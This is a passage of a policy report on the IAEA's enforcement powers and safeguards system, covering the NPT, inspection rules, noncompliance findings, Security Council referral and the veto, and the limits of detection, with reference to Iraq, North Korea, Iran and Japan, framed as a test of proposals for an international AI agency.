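# IAEA Enforcement Powers and Their Record Against Iraq, North Korea and Iran

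## What the IAEA is and what states promise it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material to make weapons. When a state breaks its inspection agreement, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. It had last done so twenty years earlier, and sanctions were unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gave the same forecast. The Council met on the matter in late October, but observers still saw the report as largely symbolic,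 according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Some people who want international limits on advanced AI take the IAEA as their model and expect an AI agency to stop dangerous development as well as detect it. The IAEA's dealings with Iraq, North Korea and Iran are the closest thing to a test of that expectation.

### Founding and double task

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, called for international control of nuclear weapons before anyone had used one (Thomas and White, *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization*, 2026). Governments eventually built something more modest. President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly laid the groundwork for an agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology and guard against its misuse. Governments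 approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. The text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

Article II of the Statute gives the agency two tasks. It is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nothing it supplies or supervises furthers a military purpose. Both tasks concern much of the same equipment. An IAEA safeguards document from the 1960s, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), acknowledges that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons.

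The IAEA's Statute describes a more powerful agency than the one that exists. Under Article IX, members could hand over enriched uranium and plutonium to the agency, which would store them in its own depots, protect them against "forcible seizure" and spread them around the world so that no one region held too much. Article VII counts guards among the agency's staff. Where the agency supported a project, its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material supplied.

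The agency never became the world's main nuclear supplier. States bought reactors and fuel from one another, and IAEA inspectors checked what the parties asked them to check. The Board approved the first inspection rules, published as *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), on 31 January 1961. Agreements under rules from later that decade covered only specified facilities or materials, according to a comparison the IAEA prepared for its members. A country could therefore have one reactor under inspection and another, which it had built itself, that inspectors never saw.

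### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force from 1970, closed that gap for the states that joined. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, keep their weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that show whether the material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, the treaty recognizes these states' right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty does not bind them.

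In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons opposed the provision that only states without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States signed an agreement in 1977 to accept IAEA safeguards on its own territory, and it took effect in 1980. The division remains, though, and it matters for enforcement because the five states that may keep nuclear weapons are also the five that can veto Security Council decisions.

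### Enriched uranium and plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to manufacture both.

Uranium from a mine contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope, or variety of the element, that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today usually by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

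Those percentages are a misleading measure of the work enrichment takes. In natural uranium, there are roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, so a plant making ordinary reactor fuel has already removed about 120 of the 140. At 60 percent, the level of Iran's most sensitive stock, there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235. This is why ABC News could describe 60 percent as a short technical step from 90. For the same reason, a civilian enrichment plant worries other governments even when its owner has broken no rule, since the same machines can go on to enrich the uranium to weapons-grade.

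Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The spent fuel is dangerously radioactive, and a state must dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. A country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant cannot use its plutonium in a bomb. North Korea pursued plutonium first and added enrichment later, while the disputes over Iran have mostly concerned centrifuges.

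### Who does what

The Secretariat is the IAEA's staff, including its inspectors. It is led by the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, whom the Board appoints for four years with the approval of the full membership. Under Article VII of the Statute, staff may not take instructions from any government, but the Director General works under the authority and control of the Board. In a dispute over a state's conduct, the Secretariat gathers and reports the facts, and the Board decides whether they amount to a breach.

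Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference elects most of the Board, approves the budget or sends it back, and can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority on the Board's recommendation. Article V exempts reports of noncompliance from the Conference's approval.

That makes the composition of the Board important, and Article VI fills its 35 seats in two ways. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, wherever they are. It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions that the ten do not already cover. The General Conference elects the other 22:

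| Region | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| Rotating between the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East | 1 |
| Rotating between Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |

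The Board has 22 elected members and 13 designated ones. Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can name them again. Elected members serve for two years, and most of them must then stand aside for a term. The leading nuclear countries are therefore on the Board more or less permanently, while the rest take turns.

No member of the Board has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but other decisions normally need only a simple majority of those voting. In the September 2026 vote on Iran, Russia, China and Niger were outvoted. Eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it was behind on its dues. Under Article XIX, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote.

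The Security Council works differently from the IAEA's Board. It belongs to the United Nations, of which the IAEA is an independent partner, and under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can impose sanctions that bind every state or authorize force. A resolution fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. Eight days after the Board's vote, Russia and China blocked a US proposal to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and two abstained, Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reported. The panel lost its mandate, although the same majority would have been more than enough to pass a resolution on the IAEA's Board.

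### What a state must declare

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Nearly all of these agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

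The state's central promise is to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control, for the sole purpose of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. Most of the rest of the agreement covers how the state accounts for this material. The state must run a national accounting system that divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure whatever enters and leaves. It sends the IAEA an opening inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports every change in stock monthly and sends a full balance whenever an operator has measured everything on hand.

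The balance is a simple sum. Suppose a fuel plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. The books should show 520. If staff measure the stock and find 518, the missing 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". A gap need not mean theft or diversion (use of the material for weapons or for an unknown purpose), since scales are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each area therefore gives the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. At a larger plant, more material can be missing without exceeding the margin of error.

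The state must also give the IAEA design information for each facility, including its purpose, capacity, layout and the path nuclear material takes through it. For a new facility, this is due "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, which leaves the deadline open to dispute. The state must also notify the IAEA of sizeable exports and imports of nuclear material, and report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount.

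Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing. A state can also ask for exemptions for small quantities, up to one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium. It can withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine reactors, if it first tells the IAEA and makes an arrangement with it. The agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT, which became a serious matter when North Korea announced that it was leaving.

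### A routine inspection

The Director General proposes inspectors by name, and the state's government has 30 days to accept or object. If it keeps refusing, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice before visiting plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice for most other places. It may make some visits, chosen at random, without notice.

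On site, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports to the IAEA. They count and weigh items, take their own measurements and check that the plant's instruments read correctly. They watch the operator draw samples where material flows in and out, and take duplicates, which the agency can have analysed elsewhere. They may not run equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, and government officials may accompany them throughout.

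Inspectors can't watch every container, so they rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal is a tag that shows signs of tampering. If a container's seal is intact six months later, inspectors can assume the contents are unchanged and don't need to measure them again. Cameras serve the same purpose for a room or a storage pond. The aim is "continuity of knowledge", the model text's term for an unbroken record of where the material is. If the cameras stop recording for a year, inspectors can later establish what is there, but they may not be able to reconstruct what was removed in the meantime.

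The drafters wanted to limit the burden on industry, so the number and length of inspections must be the minimum that the job requires. A reactor may receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the ceiling rises with the quantity and is never below 450 inspector-days. The agency compares materials using a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, this is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment as a fraction. A tonne of uranium at 5 percent is 2.5 effective kilograms, and at 60 percent it is 360. Sites with no more than five effective kilograms get at most one routine visit a year.

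The tightest limit is on where inspectors may go. On a routine inspection they may visit only "strategic points" that the agency and the state have specified beforehand, and see the accounting records. This is much less than the access to all places that the Statute offered for the agency's own projects. A government that builds a second, secret plant breaks its promise to put all its material under safeguards, but the seals and cameras at the first plant will not reveal the second. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside inspected sites until 1991, and its discovery led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

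## What the IAEA may do when it finds a breach

When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the strongest step the IAEA can take is to report it to the UN Security Council. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure in a single paragraph. According to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015), a study by a former Australian diplomat, the drafters had in mind projects that the agency itself would supply, but governments later came to read the paragraph as covering all safeguards agreements.

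### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any noncompliance to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit" the report to the Board. If the Board finds noncompliance, it must call on the state to remedy it at once, and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), an article by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, notes that the Board can make its finding, its call for a remedy and its report together or one after another.

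In practice, the process is slower and involves more people. An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the plant's operator or the national authorities to explain it. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to a section head, a division director and then the Deputy Director General for safeguards, a post that does not appear in the Statute. The Director General receives a monthly list of discrepancies, most of them minor, and may write to a minister or visit the capital before telling the Board. Findlay thinks this is sensible, because it lets a state correct an innocent mistake, or the agency correct its inspectors' error, without public embarrassment. The process also gives the Secretariat a good deal of influence over which cases reach the Board.

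Since 2003 the Secretariat has not felt obliged to use the word "noncompliance" in its reports. In February 2004, for example, the Director General wrote that Libya was "in breach of its obligation to comply". Goldschmidt sees no difference between the two terms, but Iran used the ambiguity to argue that its referral in 2006 had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any noncompliance. Findlay nevertheless supports the Secretariat's practice because it leaves the verdict to the governments on the Board and protects the inspectors' reputation for neutrality.

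A finding of noncompliance needs only the Board's usual simple majority, with at least two-thirds of the members present. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, 19 of its 35 members voted in favour. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, the German broadcaster DW reported.

The Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Security Council, so the Board can delay it even when it is obliged to report. In the June 2025 resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board left "the timing and content" of the report for later, as it had in its first noncompliance finding against Iran, in September 2005. It reported Iran about five months after the 2005 finding and fifteen months after the 2025 one. In June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation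 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, and again did not report Iran to the Security Council. When the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a referral that September, they told the Board, in a statement published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report and had deferred it meeting after meeting.

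A referral is a set of documents sent to the Security Council. In September 2026 the Board asked the Director General to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and the latest inspection report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Board keeps the case and can go on receiving reports and passing resolutions while the Council considers it. Findlay records that the agency's lawyers dislike the word "referral" because it suggests that the Board hands the case over.

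The agency can also refer a matter to the Security Council without finding a breach. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires it to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence. Findlay suggests that this route could be used where suspicion is strong but the evidence is not conclusive, or where a state leaves the NPT to build weapons.

### The agency's own penalties

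The IAEA can impose a few penalties without the Security Council. If a state in breach fails to take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may direct the agency or a member state to reduce or suspend assistance to that state, and may call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend the membership rights of a persistent violator.

These penalties suit the agency that its founders expected, one that would supply much of the world's nuclear fuel. If a country's only research reactor ran on fuel obtained through the IAEA, the Board could stop the next delivery and ask for the existing fuel back, and the reactor would eventually shut down. A country with its own uranium, centrifuges and engineers would lose very little. Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow,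 DW reported, and needed no help from the agency for either. The penalties therefore most affect states with small, dependent programmes, which are the least able to build a bomb.

The Board's power over assistance from other members reaches further on paper, because many countries buy reactors and fuel abroad. But the Board cannot force an unwilling supplier to comply, and it can only "call for" the return of equipment, which someone else would have to retrieve.

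Suspension from membership would take away a state's vote and any seat on the Board. It would not change the state's duty to accept inspections, which comes from the NPT and the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, even has terms for states that never joined the agency, which must pay for their own inspections. Suspension could also lead a state to leave the IAEA, since a government with no vote has less reason to stay and argue its case. A member may leave at any time by written notice.

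### Special inspections

On routine visits, inspectors see only the places agreed beforehand. If they suspect activity elsewhere, the agency can ask for a special inspection. The IAEA's model agreement allows one to check a state's report that it may have lost material, or when the agency considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, inadequate for its task. Such an inspection may mean extra visits to a known plant or access to a new location. Goldschmidt recalls that the Director General stated in January 1992 that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites.

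The agency can only request such access, however. It and the state must consult "forthwith", and inspectors may then visit additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state objects, it can ask the Board to consider the matter, and either side can take the dispute to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not agreed on a third within another 30, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. A government that wanted to empty a building would have ample time to do so before the tribunal heard any argument.

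Under paragraph 18 of the model agreement, the Board can call on a state to act without delay if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there has been no diversion. It can do this even while arbitration is under way, so the state cannot use the arbitration as a legal excuse for waiting. But inspectors still cannot enter a site if the government refuses access. The agency's first contested request, to North Korea in 1993, ended in a referral to the UN Security Council instead of an inspection.

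A refusal can still be useful to the Board. Carlson (2022) argues in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that a state that will not facilitate a special inspection is in noncompliance for that reason alone, because it has stopped the agreement from working. On this view, the Board can find noncompliance without proving what the state was hiding. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to use special inspections in roughly this way in 2008, after Syria had kept inspectors away from several suspected sites. The Board would have given Syria 30 days to provide access and then asked the Director General to make a special inspection.

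### Reporting a state without proof of diversion

Suppose inspectors find traces of processed uranium at a warehouse where the state has declared no nuclear material. The government empties the site and gives an explanation that does not match the samples. The inspectors can't show that anybody worked on a weapon, or even determine where the uranium is now.

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it judges that inspectors cannot verify "that there has been no diversion" to nuclear explosives. It does not have to establish that the state diverted anything. The paragraph applies to all material "required to be safeguarded", including material the state did not declare.

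Carlson says the negotiators did this on purpose. They thought the agency would rarely be able to prove diversion, and they wanted the Board to keep its powers when suspicion remained after inspectors had done what they could. Carlson's evidence is a 1984 history by American participants in the talks. Experts from other countries reviewed it, but the IAEA's official records are not available for comparison.

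Paragraph 19 moves much of the burden of proof to the state. Unlike a criminal defendant, who may stay silent while the prosecutor tries to prove the charge, a government that stays silent strengthens the case against it, because its silence is part of what prevents verification. The state does have some protection, since the Board must consider how much assurance past inspections have given and must allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide more. If the state does not use that opportunity, the Board has a further reason to act.

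It is less clear how far the burden of proof moves. Carlson holds that the Board should find diversion only if it is more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding, and may not infer a weapons purpose simply because it does not know the real one. But a paragraph 19 report does not require a finding of diversion. The IAEA's account of the rule includes cases in which it could not verify "owing to technical or other circumstances", which might be nobody's fault. On this reading, the Board could report a state to the Security Council because an earthquake had buried its uranium store.

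Iran made an argument of this kind in September 2026, when its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed was "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reported. Under the model agreement, if unusual circumstances restrict access, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. No state had used this provision by 2022, according to Carlson. Iran's argument also covered only the bombed sites, but in the months before the September vote it had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility, damaged or not, according to the four governments' statement to the Board.

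In June 2025 the Board made three findings against Iran. It found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material was noncompliance under Article XII.C, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion (paragraph 19), and that the matter raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4. If Iran refuted one of these grounds, the other two would still apply. The model agreement also excludes paragraph 19 findings from arbitration, so a state can contest the need for a special inspection before a tribunal, but not the Board's conclusion that the agency cannot rule out diversion.

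### The dispute over the word "noncompliance"

No binding text defines noncompliance, and the word does not appear in the NPT or in INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, which has no legal status, defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which Findlay calls circular. By 2015 the Secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violations, and the Board had found six of them in noncompliance. The Board only expressed concern about South Korea and Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments.

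Carlson wants the IAEA and its members to agree on a definition of "non-compliance", perhaps in a revised Glossary. He proposes defining it as a "material breach", a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose, such as diverting nuclear material or refusing to cooperate. If a state has failed to declare material, he argues, the Board should initially presume that the failure may be part of a plan to divert it. The state could rebut that presumption by showing, for instance, that its regulators were badly trained or had misunderstood the rules, though a hidden enrichment plant would be very hard to explain this way.

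Agreement along these lines would give inspectors and governments the same questions to ask, but it would probably not settle the difficult cases. Carlson also describes noncompliance as a breach serious enough to take to the Security Council, so Board members who disagree about involving the Council will disagree about whether a breach counts as noncompliance.

Goldschmidt would give the Board less discretion. Under his proposal, a state is in noncompliance if it has failed to declare nuclear material or activities over a long period, or has deliberately concealed them, whatever its excuse. South Korea and Egypt both meet that test. He would also have the Board treat any special report on a single state as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General specifies otherwise. The Board could still be lenient towards a state that cooperated. In 2004 it reported Libya to the Security Council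 "for information purposes only", and the Council responded with a statement welcoming Libya's cooperation. The main benefit would be that violators could no longer point to the milder treatment of others, as Iran has done in its own defence.

One objection is that the Secretariat, knowing what a special report would set off, would mention serious problems only in its less detailed annual report. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because a cover-up that later came to light would ruin the agency's credibility. His argument is less convincing for ordinary caution than for deliberate concealment, since officials already have many chances to settle a matter quietly and the rule would give them another reason to do so. Goldschmidt also accepts that the Board may decline to make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one, so similar reports could still lead to different verdicts.

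A more ambitious part of Goldschmidt's plan concerns what happens after a finding. The Security Council would adopt two standing resolutions that named no country:

- If a state gave notice of leaving the NPT after the Board had found it in noncompliance, the notice would count as a threat to international peace. The state would have to surrender all materials and equipment that it had received under its safeguards agreements.
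- If a state in noncompliance did not cooperate fully with the IAEA, it would have to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation for a time.

The attraction is that the permanent members would have to agree only once, before they knew whose ally would be the first offender. After that, a majority on the IAEA's Board could trigger binding consequences that nobody could veto. The main obstacle is that each permanent member would be giving up its power to protect a partner in a future crisis, and Russia and China would have to consent to a procedure that they have just watched the Board use against Iran. Heavy consequences would also make some Board members more reluctant to vote for a noncompliance finding, which would work against the consistency that Goldschmidt wants. The Council would still need a way to make a defiant state switch off its centrifuges.

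Findlay argues against making the process automatic. Every case has been different, and none has followed the simple sequence in the Statute. Any definition of a breach would be hard to apply in ambiguous cases, where the Board most needs guidance. Governments also keep the rules vague because they know the rules may one day be applied to them. Findlay would preserve the Board's freedom to seek diplomatic solutions, but would make states more accountable by publishing the annual safeguards report, which normally goes only to member states.

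The two delays over Iran support this view only in part. In November 2003 the Board did not report Iran after its government agreed to sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. The delay helped secure a pause of some months, but the following summer Iran gave notice that it would resume some of the work. During the second delay, from June 2025 to September 2026, Iran's cooperation got worse. Flexibility is most useful when a government fears a referral enough to negotiate to avoid it.

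A definition of noncompliance would have made little difference to the later delay, because the Board had no trouble finding Iran in noncompliance but hesitated to report it to the Security Council. A fixed deadline for reporting would address that hesitation directly, but would take away the time for bargaining that Findlay values.

### The Security Council and the veto

A report from the Board does not oblige the Security Council to act. To use its strongest powers, the Council must determine under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade bans, asset freezes and cuts in transport links, and authorize military action if it considers these inadequate. Such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

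After the Board's 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association. The legal procedure was the same in September 2026, but the permanent members no longer agreed. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the day after the Board's vote, Russia's envoy told the Council that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances".

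An expected veto in the Security Council also weakens the IAEA's Board. A government that is sure a permanent member will block action against it has little reason to offer the Board concessions to avoid being reported to the Council.

The veto can also keep sanctions in place. If the Council imposed them without an end date, it needs another resolution to lift them, which any permanent member can block. But states enforce sanctions through their ports, banks and customs offices, so a powerful state can undermine them by ignoring them. The UN sanctions on Iran lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025 through a procedure that China and Russia regard as void. They and Iran told the Board so in September 2026, in the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement* (2026). China and Russia could not undo the restored sanctions with a veto, but they could decline to apply them.

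### Leaving the NPT

A state can also withdraw from the NPT under Article X if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and explain what the events are. Article X makes no exception for a state already in breach. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

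Withdrawal from the NPT also ends the safeguards agreement and the inspectors' right to enter, but the state keeps the reactors, centrifuges and uranium it acquired as a member. Older agreements on particular facilities may take effect again, since the IAEA's model text only suspends them while the comprehensive agreement is in force. A promise not to put IAEA-supplied items to military use also continues. Neither the older agreements nor this promise would cover a plant that the state had built itself.

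Goldschmidt meant the first of the two standing resolutions to address this gap. Without it, the Council would have only the three-month notice period to agree on a response before inspectors lost their legal right of access. The Board took five times as long just to report Iran to the Council. The Council could still act after the notice period, because Chapter VII also applies to states outside the NPT, but any permanent member could veto the action.

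## Why safeguards detect diversion but do not prevent the capacity to build a bomb

A state that leaves the NPT can keep a working enrichment plant because the treaty does not forbid members to build one. IAEA safeguards check what a state does with its nuclear material, but they do not limit how much it may own or how skilled its engineers may become at processing it.

### What inspectors are meant to detect

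Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, defines the technical goal of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown", and deterrence of such diversion "by the risk of early detection". Carlson considers "purposes unknown" essential because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon.

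The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant." According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's current Safeguards Glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). Because the uranium figure counts only the uranium-235, a state reaches it with about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 125 kilograms at 20 percent.

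The IAEA estimates each material's "conversion time", which is how long a state would take to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. Its timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors need to notice a loss, roughly follow these estimates. The conversion times below are from the current Glossary, and the goals are from the 2001 edition, as quoted by Cochran. The IAEA was still applying the one-month goal in July 2025, when it told Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

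| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

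For the two most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found this puzzling. The conversion times assume that a state has already tested its processes and built every other part of the bomb, so a less prepared state would need longer. But Cochran and colleagues had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. If so, a state could make a bomb from less material than inspectors plan their work around.

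The Glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says it should grow with the IAEA's ability to detect diversion. Deterrence must also depend on what a government thinks will happen after detection, which inspectors do not control.

### Why enrichment and reprocessing are legal

Article IV of the NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they keep their promise not to acquire weapons. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and American officials have at times argued that this means there is no specific right to enrich. Iran and many developing countries read the article as covering every stage of making and recycling fuel. Even on the American reading, the treaty prohibits neither activity.

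The NPT does not cap enrichment or stockpiling, and its negotiators knew this. In 1968 William Foster, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that neither activity would violate the ban on making weapons if it was part of a peaceful programme and under safeguards. A state can agree to a cap in a separate deal, as Iran did in 2015.

There were practical reasons to verify material instead of capability. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with accounting records. They cannot measure a country's engineering talent the same way, and a rule limiting it would be hard to write. Verifying material was also easier for governments to accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the pressures on negotiators of nuclear agreements, including the need to protect commercial secrets, limit costs and disruption,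 keep national industries competitive and respect sovereignty. A treaty closing enrichment plants would have hurt industry much more than one requiring inspections.

As a result, a state can move much closer to a bomb without breaking its safeguards agreement. According to the BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency*, Iran was producing enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one weapon a month in early 2025. The IAEA reported the growing stockpile to its members. The Board found Iran in noncompliance that June over undeclared material and poor cooperation. Enriching declared uranium to 60 percent did not in itself breach the agreement.

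### Japan's plutonium

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly without having built one. Japan has a great deal of it and is in good standing with the IAEA.

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 34.5 tonnes of this was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed spent fuel for Japanese power companies. The other 9.9 tonnes, or about 1,240 significant quantities, was in Japan. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use and that it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

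Japan reprocesses spent fuel to make better use of uranium and to reduce the volume and toxicity of the most radioactive waste, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*. Power companies are supposed to use up the plutonium by mixing it with uranium in reactor fuel, but they have been slow to do so. In 2018 the government adopted a policy of reducing the plutonium stock, then 45.7 tonnes (The Japan Times, 2019). Seven years later it was only 1.3 tonnes smaller. No reactor in Japan started using new plutonium fuel in 2025, and a shipment of finished fuel from France raised the amount of plutonium in the country by about 1.3 tonnes.

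About a third of the plutonium in Japan consists of isotopes that do not readily sustain a chain reaction, which makes it less convenient to use than plutonium that a state produces for weapons. The IAEA still applies the 8-kilogram threshold to it. The agency estimates that a fully prepared state could turn the plutonium in this kind of unused reactor fuel into bomb parts in one to three weeks.

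Japan reports its plutonium holdings under voluntary guidelines that nine countries, including the five recognized nuclear powers, drew up in the 1990s. The guidelines make stocks more visible but do not cap them. Of the four participants without nuclear weapons, Japan holds tonnes of plutonium, and Germany, Belgium and Switzerland have almost none. China's figures for 2024 were missing.

Japan's unfinished reprocessing plant at Rokkasho will also make detection harder. It is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which is about 1 percent plutonium, so it would separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium annually. The IAEA's Glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1 percent for a plutonium reprocessing plant, which here would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can add cameras, seals and more frequent balances, but the yearly accounts alone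 could not show that enough plutonium for one bomb had gone missing.

None of this is evidence that Japan wants a bomb. The IAEA's assurance covers only where the plutonium is and what Japan has done with it so far. If a future government decided to build a bomb, it would already have the plutonium.

### How much warning inspectors can give

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Iran's stock of enriched uranium before the attacks of June 2025 shows how breakout time compares with the IAEA's timeliness goals.

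The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. The agency's rule of thumb, reported by Fortune (2025), is that about 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium is enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further, which gives about the same total.

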